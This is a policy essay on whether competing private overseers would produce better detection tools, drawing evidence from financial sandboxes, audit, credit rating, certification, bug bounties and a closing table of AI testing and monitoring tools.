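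Behn and colleagues could detect these underestimates because Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, has collected details of large loans from banks across the country since 1993. During the study period, its register covered every exposure of at least €1.5 million. From 2008, banks also had to report their estimates of default risk and their losses on each loan. The register is a fairly simple database, but it lets a supervisor compare different banks' estimates of the same company's default risk. A bank that benefited from low estimates would have had little reason to pay a vendor for this comparison.

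Supervisors have also checked banks' figures directly. In 2013, the European Central Bank reviewed the loans of 25 German banks, which then had to set aside about €3 billion more for losses on corporate loans. Banks that relied more on their own models tended to need larger corrections, although the relationship was not strong.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body, inspects American brokers and enforces rules. It runs BrokerCheck, a public website that lists complaints and penalties against individual brokers, so customers can avoid those with bad records. Charoenwong and colleagues used its records to measure misconduct. FINRA does not have to win brokers as clients, so it can publish information they would rather keep private.

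Supervisors' more ambitious tools have come slowly. In 2014, the Bank of England's chief economist, Andy Haldane, described his dream that regulators would track money around the world in near real time on a bank of monitors. Hadfield and Clark report that some experiments towards this had begun by 2021. The Bank of England's work on Hertha is a small step in the same direction, but in 2025 it was still limited to simulated payments in one country. This supports Hadfield and Clark's view that public bodies are slow to innovate, though privacy law and the difficulty of sharing data would slow a private regulator too.

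Public bodies can also develop new tools with private companies. Lucinity, which sells software for detecting financial crime, describes in *Charting a New Course Against FinCrime* how its data scientists worked with BIS on Aurora. BIS could use their skills without letting banks choose their own overseers. Lucinity helped build a test that counted missed launderers because BIS wanted to know how many there were.

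## Regulatory sandboxes

Companies in a regulatory sandbox try new products on real customers, unlike Aurora and Hertha, which tested detection methods on artificial payments. A regulator supervises the trials and often relaxes some rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, opened the first sandbox in 2016. More than 95 other regulators have copied it, according to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*.

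Most sandboxes test financial products, not oversight technology. They are still useful evidence of what inventors do when a regulator gives them some attention and access to a market. Singapore has gone further by using a similar programme to try out companies that test AI.

### How the FCA's sandbox works

A company applies with a plan for its test. Under the five conditions in the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the company must carry out or support financial business in the UK, offer something genuinely new, show a benefit to consumers, need the sandbox, and be ready to start. The FCA accepted 50 of the first 146 applicants, or 34%. The FCA's *Innovation Insights* gives an acceptance rate of 13% for 2025, so either the FCA has become choosier or the applicants have become weaker.

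The FCA can then relax its rules in several ways. Most often it grants a restricted authorisation, which lets a start-up do regulated business up to a fixed volume and sets requirements in proportion to the test. It can also waive particular rules, give guidance on how a rule applies, or write a letter saying it will not take enforcement action.

The company works with a case officer to design the test, which usually lasts up to six months, and to agree on safeguards. One company promised to sell customers' homes within 90 days or lend them 95% of the home's value without interest, so the FCA made it hold extra capital to cover those loans. Companies that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee full refunds if the money went missing. Every company also needs a plan for stopping early without hurting its customers. When the test ends, the company submits a final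 report and can apply for full authorisation.

One safeguard came close to being a test of oversight. A company's software automatically sent customers financial advice, with an instruction not to act on it until a qualified adviser had confirmed that it was suitable. Because an adviser checked every case, the company could learn how often its algorithm gave bad advice before anybody lost money. The FCA did not publish the number of errors that advisers found, which other regulators could have used to judge whether automated advice needed a human check at all.

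### What the evaluations measured

The FCA evaluated the sandbox in 2017 and again in *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), which covers the FCA's whole programme of support for new products.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Finished the test | 75% of the first group |
| Moved towards a wider launch | About 90% of those that finished |
| Time to get authorisation | About 40% shorter than usual, for groups of firms in the wider programme |
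| Investment | £135 million of equity for start-ups in the first group |
| Survival | About 80% of firms that tested successfully were still operating in 2019 |

These figures show how the companies fared, but not whether customers suffered less harm or the FCA became better at spotting trouble. The FCA did argue in 2019 that consumers had benefited from new products and from established firms' efforts to match them. It also promised to collect data for clearer comparisons with similar firms it had not helped. Several years later, the FCA's *Supporting growth* still describes its data on productivity and innovation as showing more use of regulatory support "rather than clear outcome impact".

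The FCA learned about the market by watching the tests. For example, it saw banks refuse accounts to some sandbox companies, apparently as a blanket policy and partly out of fear of money laundering. These observations probably helped its supervisors, but nobody has measured how much.

### Investors and a regulator's approval

*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared firms that had just entered the FCA's sandbox with firms that would enter later, a comparison missing from the early FCA figures. This was possible because the FCA admitted firms in groups at different times. It accepted 118 firms in five groups between 2016 and 2019, and 56 of them were start-ups or small firms with enough data to study.

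Firms raised about 15% more capital, or about $700,000, over the two years after entering the sandbox. Their chance of raising money in any given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%. The second result is easier to interpret because most firms raise nothing in most quarters, and with so many zeros the 15% estimate depends partly on the units used to measure the money.

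Cornelli and colleagues found almost the same effect when they matched 54 of the firms with 158 similar ones that never entered. About 75% of the sandbox firms survived to early 2022, compared with about 60% of the others. Sandbox firms' chance of receiving a patent in any quarter also rose from 0.8% to 1.6%.

The FCA chose firms it considered innovative, so some of them might have done well anyway. Firms may also have waited to raise money until they were in the sandbox. The effect on funding faded after about two years, which is consistent with delayed fundraising but also with a real, temporary boost.

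The effect was stronger for younger firms, foreign investors and investors who had not backed the firm before. It was about half as large when the chief executive had a background in financial law. So the sandbox seems to have reassured investors who could not easily judge a firm for themselves, and to have given firms legal guidance they would otherwise have had to buy.

The reassurance to investors is encouraging for regulatory markets, because a company has a reason to choose a demanding regulator if investors will trust it more after the examination. But the firms in the sandbox could not have gone to a rival of the FCA for an easier examination, and a private regulator competing for clients would have to earn the same trust. Investors also mainly want to know whether a company will get its authorisation and make money, and they would care much less about a fault that harmed strangers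 rather than the company. The legal guidance lowered the cost of complying but did not directly improve detection.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found signs that the sandbox had benefits beyond the firms that took part. But benefits to the financial technology industry do not show that it was better supervised.

### How many firms sold oversight tools

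Few of the FCA's sandbox firms seem to have sold compliance or monitoring tools. Most firms accepted since 2016 worked on blockchain and similar technologies, according to FX News Group's *DLT, crypto at the core of most business models*, which mentions only "a number of firms" using RegTech or AI. In 2025, RegTech firms made about 16 (8%) of the 194 applications to the sandbox and a related advice service.

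RegTech firms were much keener on the FCA's new Supercharged Sandbox, which offers shared data and AI tools. They made 38% of its 132 applications, or about 50. The difference makes sense because a company that sells monitoring software to banks often needs no authorisation of its own, so relaxed rules are of little use to it, but data for training and testing its software is hard to get. A government that wanted more invention in oversight might therefore do better to supply data than to relax rules. The comparison is rough, though, because the Supercharged Sandbox is aimed at AI and would attract software companies of all kinds.

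Many RegTech products are not meant to detect anything. Amplifi, which the FCA presents as a success, uses AI to make financial and legal disclosures clearer to customers. It tested its product in the sandbox in 2022 and 2023, raised about £2.7 million and won a second place in 2026. Clearer disclosures may well help customers, but they would not expose a bank that was cheating them.

Neither the FCA's 2017 report nor Cornelli and colleagues measured whether any firm's tool detected more than the method it replaced. The FCA has tended to count commercial progress. ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes* quotes the FCA's finding that almost six in ten small firms from two earlier pilots had made "positive progress", which included funding, partnerships, product launches and industry awards. A firm could achieve all of these with a monitoring tool that finds no more fraud than the method it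 replaced.

### TechSprints

The FCA also runs TechSprints, short events in which teams build prototypes to solve a problem the FCA sets. It held the first, on access to financial services, in April 2016 and five more over the next three years. AIR's *The FCA's Innovation Journey* (2021), a case study by a former American bank regulator, treats the FCA's RegTech work as a second stream of innovation, much less well known than the sandbox.

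The FCA's *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective Report 2024 to 2025* lists a TechSprint demonstration day for tools that detect market abuse, such as insider dealing. Other TechSprints aim to improve products. Two in 2025 dealt with data on small businesses and mortgages, and the FCA accepted about 20 of the 39 applicants.

A TechSprint on detection offers much of what Hadfield and Clark want from a regulatory market, with private engineers competing and trying several methods at once. But no team can win by being lenient, because they are all trying to impress a regulator. The regulator also chooses the problem, so teams may work on something no bank would have paid them to solve.

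The weak point is turning a prototype into a finished tool, which takes years. Unless the regulator buys the finished tool, the team has to sell it to banks, which may prefer software that cuts their costs. Prototypes are also hard to judge, because a polished demonstration gives little indication of how many offenders a tool would miss. The FCA could instead score teams on a test like Aurora and pay a prize large enough to finance the further work.

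### Singapore's pairing of AI companies and testers

In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. Assurance means independent checking of claims about a company or product. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the pilot paired 17 organisations that already used generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies, from Singapore and eight other places.

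The organisers wanted to test whole applications, because most existing work tested the underlying models. Applications are harder to test in some respects. A hospital can tolerate fewer errors than a shop using a customer service chatbot, so a tester cannot use one standard for both. An application also connects a model to an organisation's data and software, and any of these connections can fail even if the model works well.

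According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, IMDA and the foundation concluded that testing could not do without human experts, who were needed both to choose suitable tests and to make sense of the results. One participant in the announcement said the technology was not good enough "for us to blindly trust". AI models have improved a great deal since then, so automated testing may now need less human help. But someone still has to decide what counts as a failure in a particular hospital or shop.

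The pilot fed into a Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications. As AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* describes it, the kit covered four risks when it went out for consultation:

- false statements that the AI invents
- undesirable content
- disclosure of private data
- vulnerability to deliberate attack

The organisers also planned to use the findings in the foundation's open-source testing tools. A public body gathered what private testers had learned and shared it with everyone, but a tester with a valuable method would still have had reason to keep it secret.

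At least one tester has developed its own method. TechEdt's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes an index that grades AI systems on a five-level scale for each of several qualities. Its case studies include work connected with the pilot. Unlike a licence with a single threshold, a scale could reward AI companies for doing better than a bare pass. However, the index grades the AI system and not the tester, so a customer who sees a top grade can't tell whether the system is excellent or the tester missed its faults.

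The pilot has the same gap. With 17 organisations and 16 testers, most applications probably had only one tester, so nobody could compare what different testers found in the same application. IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing Global AI Assurance Sandbox on 7 July 2025. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) lists the sandbox's aims as making generative AI easier to adopt, informing testing standards and helping an assurance market grow. The sandbox could make such comparisons possible by having a second tester recheck a few applications.

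### The European Union's AI sandboxes

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. Companies join voluntarily and can develop, train and test an AI system under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. In August 2025, only Spain had a sandbox running and 16 countries had not announced any plans, according to a count cited in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026).

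The EU therefore postponed the deadline by a year, to 2 August 2027. The amending law, set out in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), also allows the EU's AI Office to run its own sandbox and give smaller companies priority. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, less than a week before the old deadline.

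Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems. By December, the Spanish authority had used the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. The guidelines are modest but useful, because companies badly need such detail. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards on high-risk AI. As of October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025). The delay supports Hadfield and Clark's complaint that institutions are slow. Spain's guidelines suggest that a public authority can supply some of the missing detail if it has real systems to examine.

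Marcelin warns that AI companies might choose the less stringent national sandboxes. Overseers would then be competing, but in the way that critics of regulatory markets fear. This could happen even though the overseers are public bodies, because a country may want to attract AI companies as much as a private regulator wants fees.

Common rules would limit the problem. The European Commission published draft rules for all AI sandboxes in December 2025, and in September 2026 it proposed broader principles for sandboxes of every kind. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the September proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed on common principles on 4 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times (*Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). But the more closely the rules specify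 what a sandbox does, the less the EU will learn from 27 countries trying different methods.

### How a sandbox could test competition

Sandboxes show that companies will bring new products, and sometimes new ways of testing, when a public body supplies access and a problem to solve. They provide little evidence about competition between overseers. The FCA's sandbox has only one overseer. Singapore's pilot had 16 testers, but the organisers matched them with clients, and no tester needed a better method to keep its licence.

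A sandbox like Singapore's could test competition directly. Suppose 40 organisations join, each with one application. Half choose their own testers and can switch every year, while the organisers assign testers to the other half at random. The organisers plant ten faults in each application, or 200 in each half. If testers found 60% of the faults in one half and 50% in the other, the gap would be about twice its standard error, just large enough to be unlikely by chance. In practice the organisers would need more applications, because a tester that misses one fault in an application is more likely to miss others there.

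The two halves would need separate testers, because a tester that developed a better testing method to attract clients in one half would probably use it in the other half too. The experiment would also have to run for several years to give testers time to invent better ones.

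## Audit, credit rating, certification and bug bounty markets

In several markets, companies have chosen and paid private overseers for decades. Auditors check their accounts, rating agencies assess their debts, and certifiers inspect their data security or quality controls. Unlike the testers in Singapore's pilot, these overseers have to win their own clients. Software companies also pay outsiders for each flaw they find.

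### AI in financial audit

A listed company pays an auditor to check its accounts, mainly for the benefit of investors. In *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* (2022), Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues studied the 36 largest American audit firms. They used the career profiles of more than 310,000 employees to count the AI specialists at each firm between 2010 and 2019. They also interviewed 17 partners from the eight largest firms.

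They judged quality mainly by restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. If an auditor catches an error before publication, the company has nothing to restate. The table shows what followed when the share of AI specialists at a firm rose by one standard deviation over three years.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of a restatement | Down 5.0% |
| Likelihood of a material (serious) restatement | Down 1.4% |
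| Likelihood of an SEC investigation related to a restatement | Down 0.3% |
| Audit fees | Down 0.9% after one year and 2.1% after three |
| Accounting staff | Down 3.6% after three years and 7.1% after four |
| Junior accounting staff | Down 5.7% after three years and 11.8% after four |

This is good evidence for Hadfield and Clark's claim, because private overseers paid by their clients seem to have invested in technology that improved detection and cut costs. The effect on restatements was larger from 2014 to 2017 than in earlier years, as expected if the tools were improving. It came entirely from the auditors' AI, not their clients', and hiring people with general software skills did not produce it. These checks make it less likely that the firms hiring more AI specialists were simply better run, though they cannot rule it out.

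*How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* also finds better audits at offices that adopted AI. Their auditors gave more accurate opinions on companies' internal controls and on whether a company could stay in business. The second kind of opinion is a useful test of detection because researchers can check whether the company later failed. However, this study finds that fees did not change and that audit jobs increased, especially at junior and middle levels. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things, since Fedyk and colleagues found that firms develop AI centrally and that counting AI staff by office gave much weaker results. Both studies support the claim about quality, but it is unclear who received the savings.

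Restatements are also an ambiguous measure. Suppose that 100 companies have errors in their accounts and auditors catch 60 of them. If somebody later discovers half of the other 40, there are 20 restatements. With a better tool that catches 70 errors, there would be 15 restatements if half of the missed errors were still discovered. But the number would also fall to 15 if the auditors did no better and people discovered only 15 of the 40 errors they missed.

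*Client AI Adoption and Auditing* found that, among American public companies from 2010 to 2022, those that adopted AI for their products were more likely to restate their accounts later, but had no more material misstatements. It attributes the extra restatements to closer scrutiny by auditors, which uncovered more errors. This study therefore treats more restatements as a sign of better detection, although another treats fewer as a sign of better auditing. Each could be right in its own setting, but a government could not safely reward private regulators on such an ambiguous measure.

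Auditors invest in detecting errors even though their clients might prefer not to hear about them. One likely reason is that American investors can sue an auditor over false accounts and a public board inspects auditors' work, so missing an error can harm the auditor too. Competition may also have helped. Fedyk and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors described pressure from competitors, clients and regulators to adopt data analytics.

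Auditing standards may also have steered firms' investment in AI. Fedyk and colleagues point out that an audit is a single product with rigid standards, so firms have little room to use AI to invent new products and can more easily use it to reduce errors and costs. Hadfield and Clark hope a licence would steer investment in a similar way, although auditors work under detailed public rules about method as well as outcome.

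### What British audit firms measure

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, reviewed the use of data analytics at the six largest firms in 2015. According to Fedyk and colleagues, all six were investing heavily in it and said their main reason was to improve audits. But the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that none of the six largest firms formally measured how automated tools affected audit quality. The firms mostly counted how many audit teams used a tool, typically so that they could manage software licences, though one reported usage against a target.

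The audit firms tested their tools before using them. For example, a firm might compare a tool's output with what the firm expected. Such a test can show that a tool flags every unusual payment it should, but not that auditors who use it find more false accounts. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on the form they used to approve it, while others put them in training or guidance.

Most of the firms preferred to develop their own tools when their international networks had no suitable one. So private overseers do invent technology, as Hadfield and Clark expect, but these firms could not say how much it improved detection. They probably had little commercial reason to find out. A client cannot easily compare auditors' detection rates, and a firm that measured its own might produce embarrassing evidence for a lawsuit. A firm could estimate the improvement reasonably well by planting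 errors in old accounts and giving them to two teams, only one with the new tool.

The firms gave these answers in 2024, and their practices may have changed. In March 2026, the FRC published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which says firms should monitor AI tools for unexpected behaviour and assess any effect on audit quality, according to a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that by July some firms were using generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write up the results.

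The FRC provides some of the missing evidence by inspecting a selection of audits itself. It found that quality was "broadly stable" in 2025–26, with sustained improvement at the largest firms. The table shows how often its inspectors found problems when they examined the areas with the most significant findings.

| Area of the audit | Inspections with findings, 2024–25 | Inspections with findings, 2025–26 |
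|---|---|---|
| Falls in the value of long-term assets | 47% | 49% |
| Revenue | 19% | 24% |
| Valuation of investments and property | 33% | 29% |
| Provisions, including expected loan losses | 50% | 30% |
| Inventory | 48% | 26% |
| Ethics and independence | 53% | 36% |

Four of the six areas improved, but we can't tell from these figures whether AI helped. The FRC chooses which audits to inspect partly by risk, so the mix may have changed from year to year. The most common problem with long-term assets was that auditors did not sufficiently evaluate and challenge key assumptions. A tool that scans every transaction could find an odd payment, but it would help less when an auditor is reluctant to tell a client that its sales forecast is too optimistic.

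Reorganising the firms may have reduced that reluctance. In 2020, the four largest firms agreed to separate their British audit practices from the rest of their business, so that auditors would focus on the public interest. The FRC says this has improved audits, though it oversees the policy and so has some interest in its success. In Gujarat, too, inspectors became more accurate when their incentives changed, without any new measuring equipment.

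AI could bring back some of the conflict that this separation was meant to reduce. An auditor's software might reveal that a client is overpaying a supplier, which managers would be glad to know even if the accounts are correct. *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) reports on November 2026 guidance warning that an auditor who shows a client technology the client lacks may seem to be using it as a "basis for winning future work". Regularly offering insights on unrelated subjects can also make the auditor look too close to management. The guidance does not ban AI or add new requirements.

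A private regulator of AI could face the same temptation. Selling business advice might pay for better testing software, but the regulator would then have reason to develop whatever its clients' managers liked best.

### Credit rating agencies

Rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors originally paid for these estimates, so an agency's customers wanted them to be accurate. From the 1930s, American regulators used ratings to restrict what banks could buy, and in 1973 the SEC began using ratings from approved agencies to help set how much capital broker-dealers had to hold. In the same decade, the agencies began charging borrowers instead of investors. According to Clark and Hadfield, the legal scholar Frank Partnoy calls what borrowers were buying a "regulatory license", because regulated investors could not buy certain debts without the right rating.

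Credit rating resembled a regulatory market in which the law guarantees demand and the client pays. The agencies did invent new technology: models to rate structured finance, in which a bank pools many loans and sells claims on the repayments. Holders of junior claims take the first losses, which makes the senior claims safer. The agencies also let the banks that arranged these deals use some of their models. Standard & Poor's, for example, supplied software called CDO Evaluator. A bank could see roughly what rating a deal would get and change the loans or the size of the claims until the deal just reached the threshold for the rating it wanted.

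Suppose a pool contains two loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the senior claim loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. An agency that gives its top rating to claims with a risk of 1% or less would give it to this one. But if a fall in house prices could hurt both borrowers, the second loan might default half the time when the first does. The true risk would then be 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%.

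An agency might make only occasional mistakes of this kind if arrangers chose loans at random. But once arrangers have the model, they can look for loans whose risks it underestimates, so a small error can affect many deals. The software saved agencies and arrangers time but made the ratings easier to game.

Competition does not seem to have corrected the agencies' mistakes. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the growth of Fitch, a competitor to the two dominant agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's. As Fitch gained market share, both gave companies higher ratings. Their ratings also matched bond prices less closely and predicted defaults less accurately. The study covered ordinary corporate debt, so the weaknesses of structured finance models cannot explain the result.

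Clark and Hadfield cite the similar case of Standard & Poor's, which had to withdraw some ratings because of errors and then recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. Apparently, an agency could still win clients with generous ratings after losing its reputation for accuracy.

Clark and Hadfield mainly blame weak public oversight, and they have a strong case. The SEC approved credit rating agencies in 1973 without creating any direct oversight, and it protected them from lawsuits by people who relied on their ratings. Courts also accepted that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. A 2006 law gave the SEC more power but forbade it to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created an office to review each agency every year. Its public reports do not identify agencies that break the rules, and it cannot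 bring enforcement cases itself. Hadfield and Clark repeat this diagnosis more briefly in 2026.

Clients pay auditors too, but investors can sue auditors and public inspectors check their work. The evidence for better detection is also stronger in auditing. The two markets differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that liability and public inspection may encourage accurate tools more than competition does.

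However, Clark and Hadfield also blame too little competition, noting that Moody's and Standard & Poor's still dominate the market. They suggest limiting a private regulator's market share if necessary. But Becker and Milbourn found that ratings got worse when a third agency grew, which is evidence against this part of the diagnosis. Perhaps competition would have improved ratings if the government had punished inaccurate ones. In that case, the government would need to introduce penalties before encouraging competition.

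The government would also need to be able to carry out a threat to revoke a private regulator's licence. Clark and Hadfield note that so many financial rules depended on credit ratings that nobody believed the government would withdraw a rating agency's approval. The same could happen in AI. If three red-teaming companies tested every frontier model, revoking one company's licence could leave a third of developers without a regulator, and the other two companies could have too few staff to take them on.

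### Security certification

Companies that handle other businesses' data often need a SOC 2 report to win customers. SOC 2 is a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants for examining how a company protects data. An independent accounting firm checks the company's controls, such as limits on who can open customer records and procedures for responding to a break-in. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The company being examined chooses and pays the accounting firm.

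Vendors such as Vanta and Drata sell software that automates much of the preparation. It supplies templates for written policies and gathers evidence from a company's cloud accounts and staff records that the controls are working, so staff no longer need to collect hundreds of screenshots for the accountant. The software cannot shorten the months of observation that a Type 2 report requires.

Automation of this kind can improve detection as well as cut the cost of compliance. If four of a company's 400 employees have not turned on two-factor authentication, an accountant who checks a random sample of 25 accounts has only about a 23% chance of finding any of the four. Software that checks every account would find them all, and it could do so every day.

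But the software mostly looks for departures from a known list of controls. A company can have two-factor authentication on every account and still have a flaw in its product that exposes every customer's data. To find such a flaw, somebody has to attack the product, which takes skill and may delay a sale. A supplier has little reason to pay for this if a customer only wants to see that it has a SOC 2 report. The software's vendors can therefore do well by making reports quicker to obtain, even if they do nothing about faults the controls miss.

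### Auditors of medical devices

Clark and Hadfield were more hopeful about the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which began full operation in 2017. A manufacturer hires one private auditor to check its quality management, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the report. Without the programme, the manufacturer might need a separate audit for each country. By August 2018, the programme had 14 recognised or provisionally recognised auditors, and participating manufacturers had increased from 222 to 2,711 in about 20 months.

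This growth is weak evidence of the audits' quality. Much of it probably happened because Canada had announced that, from January 2019, it would require manufacturers of most higher-risk devices to use the programme. As with compliance software after the financial crisis, a legal duty created customers for private firms.

The programme's main invention was to replace several audits with one, an administrative change that saves manufacturers money but does not by itself find more faults. In principle, a single audit could find fewer. If five separate audits each had an independent 50% chance of catching a fault, together they would catch about 97% of faults, and a single audit would have to be far better than any of them to match this. The real loss would be much smaller, because audits that follow similar standards tend to miss the same things. A regulator could also use the time it saved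 to check the auditors.

Programme officials watch some audits as they happen, which can reveal an auditor who lacks skill or misunderstands the rules. But an auditor who knows an official is present will probably be more careful than usual. Unannounced back-checks like those in Gujarat would give a better idea of how auditors behave the rest of the time.

Clark and Hadfield hoped that access to a global market would encourage auditors to find cost-effective ways to audit. They also thought an auditor would struggle to capture five governments at once, which seems right. But the governments prescribe how auditors must work, so auditors have limited room to try new detection methods. Clark and Hadfield acknowledged that the standards might be highly prescriptive and that it was too early to judge whether the programme worked.

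### Regulators of English lawyers

English legal services come closer to a full regulatory market. Under a 2007 law, the Legal Services Board oversees the regulators of lawyers. When Clark and Hadfield wrote, there were nine approved regulators for individual lawyers. New kinds of legal business took about a third of the market within three to six years, and they innovated more and had more satisfied customers than traditional firms.

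The regulators themselves changed much less. Clark and Hadfield found "little regulatory innovation", because most of the regulators had grown out of the old professional bodies and kept using their methods. Competition was also weak because switching was difficult. A solicitor who wanted a different regulator might have to train for another profession, and firms, which could switch more easily, had few alternatives until after 2017. The case therefore shows that licensing several regulators is not enough to make them compete, not that competition fails to produce new methods of oversight.

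In the case of the law firm Axiom Ince, the Legal Services Board identified the regulator's failings only after clients had lost their money. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, the largest of the approved regulators, closed the firm in October 2023 after more than £60 million of clients' money went missing. A review for the Board concluded in 2024 that the Authority had not acted adequately, effectively or efficiently, and had not taken all the steps it could and should have taken.

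More competition would not obviously have prevented this, because a firm that misuses its clients' money would prefer a lax regulator. Honest solicitors have reason to want strict oversight because they pay into a fund that compensates clients for such losses, and their contributions rose sharply after Axiom Ince failed. A regulatory market could similarly make all of a private regulator's clients share the cost of the faults it misses. Careful companies would then have a reason to choose a regulator that is good at finding faults, provided the missed faults came to light and the fund was large enough to cover them.

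### Paying for each flaw

In a bug bounty, a software company invites outsiders to attack its product and pays them for each real security flaw they report, usually more for serious ones. The company can often confirm a report by repeating the attack, so it does not have to trust the outsider's reputation. It also has good reason to want the flaw found, because a criminal might otherwise find it.

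Bug bounties reward better detection directly because they pay for each flaw found. Suppose a searcher finds five flaws a month and earns $2,000 for each, or $10,000 in total. A new tool that helps the searcher find eight would raise that income to $16,000, so it is worth buying if it costs less than $6,000 a month. An auditor on a fixed fee earns nothing extra for finding three more errors, and may lose the client.

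Bounties failed in Bova and colleagues' model because good regulators deterred companies from behaving unsafely and then had nobody to catch. Software flaws are mostly mistakes, which programmers keep making even when someone skilled is looking for them. Each new version of a product can introduce more, so searchers have a steady supply to find. Bounties are therefore well suited to finding accidental faults in AI systems, such as a way around a chatbot's safeguards, but less suited to deterring a company from deliberately hiding a dangerous test result, because successful deterrence would leave no violations to pay bounties for.

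A bounty also cannot show that a product is safe. If nobody reports a flaw for six months, the product may be secure, or skilled searchers may have found better-paid work. The company decides which flaws it will pay for, so an AI developer might offer a bounty for flaws that let someone steal passwords but not for evidence that its model could help somebody make a weapon. The government could fill this gap by offering its own bounty and giving searchers access to the model.

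Public prizes can pay for invention before a commercial market exists. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA had teams build AI systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The organisers planted flaws in real programs so they could count the ones each system missed. In the final, the teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The winning team received $4 million, and the finalists agreed to make their systems public.

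Private engineers competed to satisfy a public body, as in the FCA's TechSprints, so none of them had to please a client whose software was being tested. Their success suggests that competition can produce better oversight technology if the buyer wants better detection and can measure it.

Payment per finding can also attract many false reports. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after receiving many worthless reports, often written with AI. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that fewer than one report in 20 had been real since the start of 2025. If each report took two hours to check, the volunteers would have spent at least 40 hours for every real flaw. People risked almost nothing by sending a false report, so the bounty rewarded them for sending as many as possible. A small deposit, returned only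 if the report is made in good faith, would discourage this.

AI had also become very good at finding real flaws. In the same month, the OpenSSL project, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, announced fixes for 12 flaws and credited the AI security company AISLE with finding all of them.

A flaw report makes nobody safer until a programmer has written and tested a fix and users have installed it. If AI makes finding flaws ten times cheaper while repairs take as long as before, unfixed flaws will pile up, and attackers can use the same tools to find them. The AI Cyber Challenge dealt with this by giving more points for a working repair than for finding a flaw. A government that paid private regulators for each fault they found in an AI system would need to hold back part of the payment until the developer had fixed it.

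## Who has built the tools for testing and monitoring AI

Hadfield and Clark consider new oversight technologies essential but write that these are "unlikely to be built in the public sector". When their article appeared in early 2026, leading private evaluators were already testing AI models with free software from a British government body.

One example could be a fluke, so the table lists some of the better-known tools for testing and monitoring AI as of December 2026.

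| Tool | Builder | Available by | Who paid | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition tests | US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | 2000 | US government | Compare the accuracy of face recognition algorithms |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | 2024 | UK government | Run and score tests of AI models |
| Zero Energy | AISI, with the security company SpecterOps | 2026 | UK government | Test whether a model can break into a well-defended network |
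| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, a non-profit | 2024 | OpenAI | Test models on very hard mathematics |
| Time horizon | METR, a non-profit | 2025 | Donors | Measure how long a task a model can complete |
| Docent | Transluce, a non-profit | 2025 | Donors | Search long records of what AI agents did |
| Evals | OpenAI | 2023 | OpenAI | Run and score tests of AI models |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | 2024 | Microsoft | Automate attacks on a model's safeguards |
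| Petri | Anthropic | 2025 | Anthropic | Use one model to probe another for bad behaviour |
| Arena | Gray Swan, a company | 2024 | Clients, sponsors and investors | Have outsiders compete to break safeguards |
| HTB AI Range | Hack The Box, a company | 2025 | Clients and investors | Compare AI agents and people at cyber defence |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular, a company | 2026 | Clients and investors | Measure a model's hacking ability |
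| Coding-agent monitors | Apollo Research, a company | 2026 | Clients and investors | Catch AI agents that misbehave at work |

Private organisations built ten of these 13 tools, so the private sector is good at building them. But only four of the ten came from companies that sell testing or monitoring. Non-profits and AI companies built the other six.

No government has yet run a mandatory market for AI oversight, so a count of tools cannot show what one would have produced. Such a count also treats a widely used framework and a niche product as equal, and it leaves out the monitoring software that companies keep private.

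The oldest tool on the list tests whether facial recognition works equally well for different demographic groups, which is what seven private regulators check in one of Hadfield and Clark's examples. NIST, a public laboratory, published such measurements in December 2019, the same month as Hadfield and Clark's first paper on AI. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others.

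### Inspect

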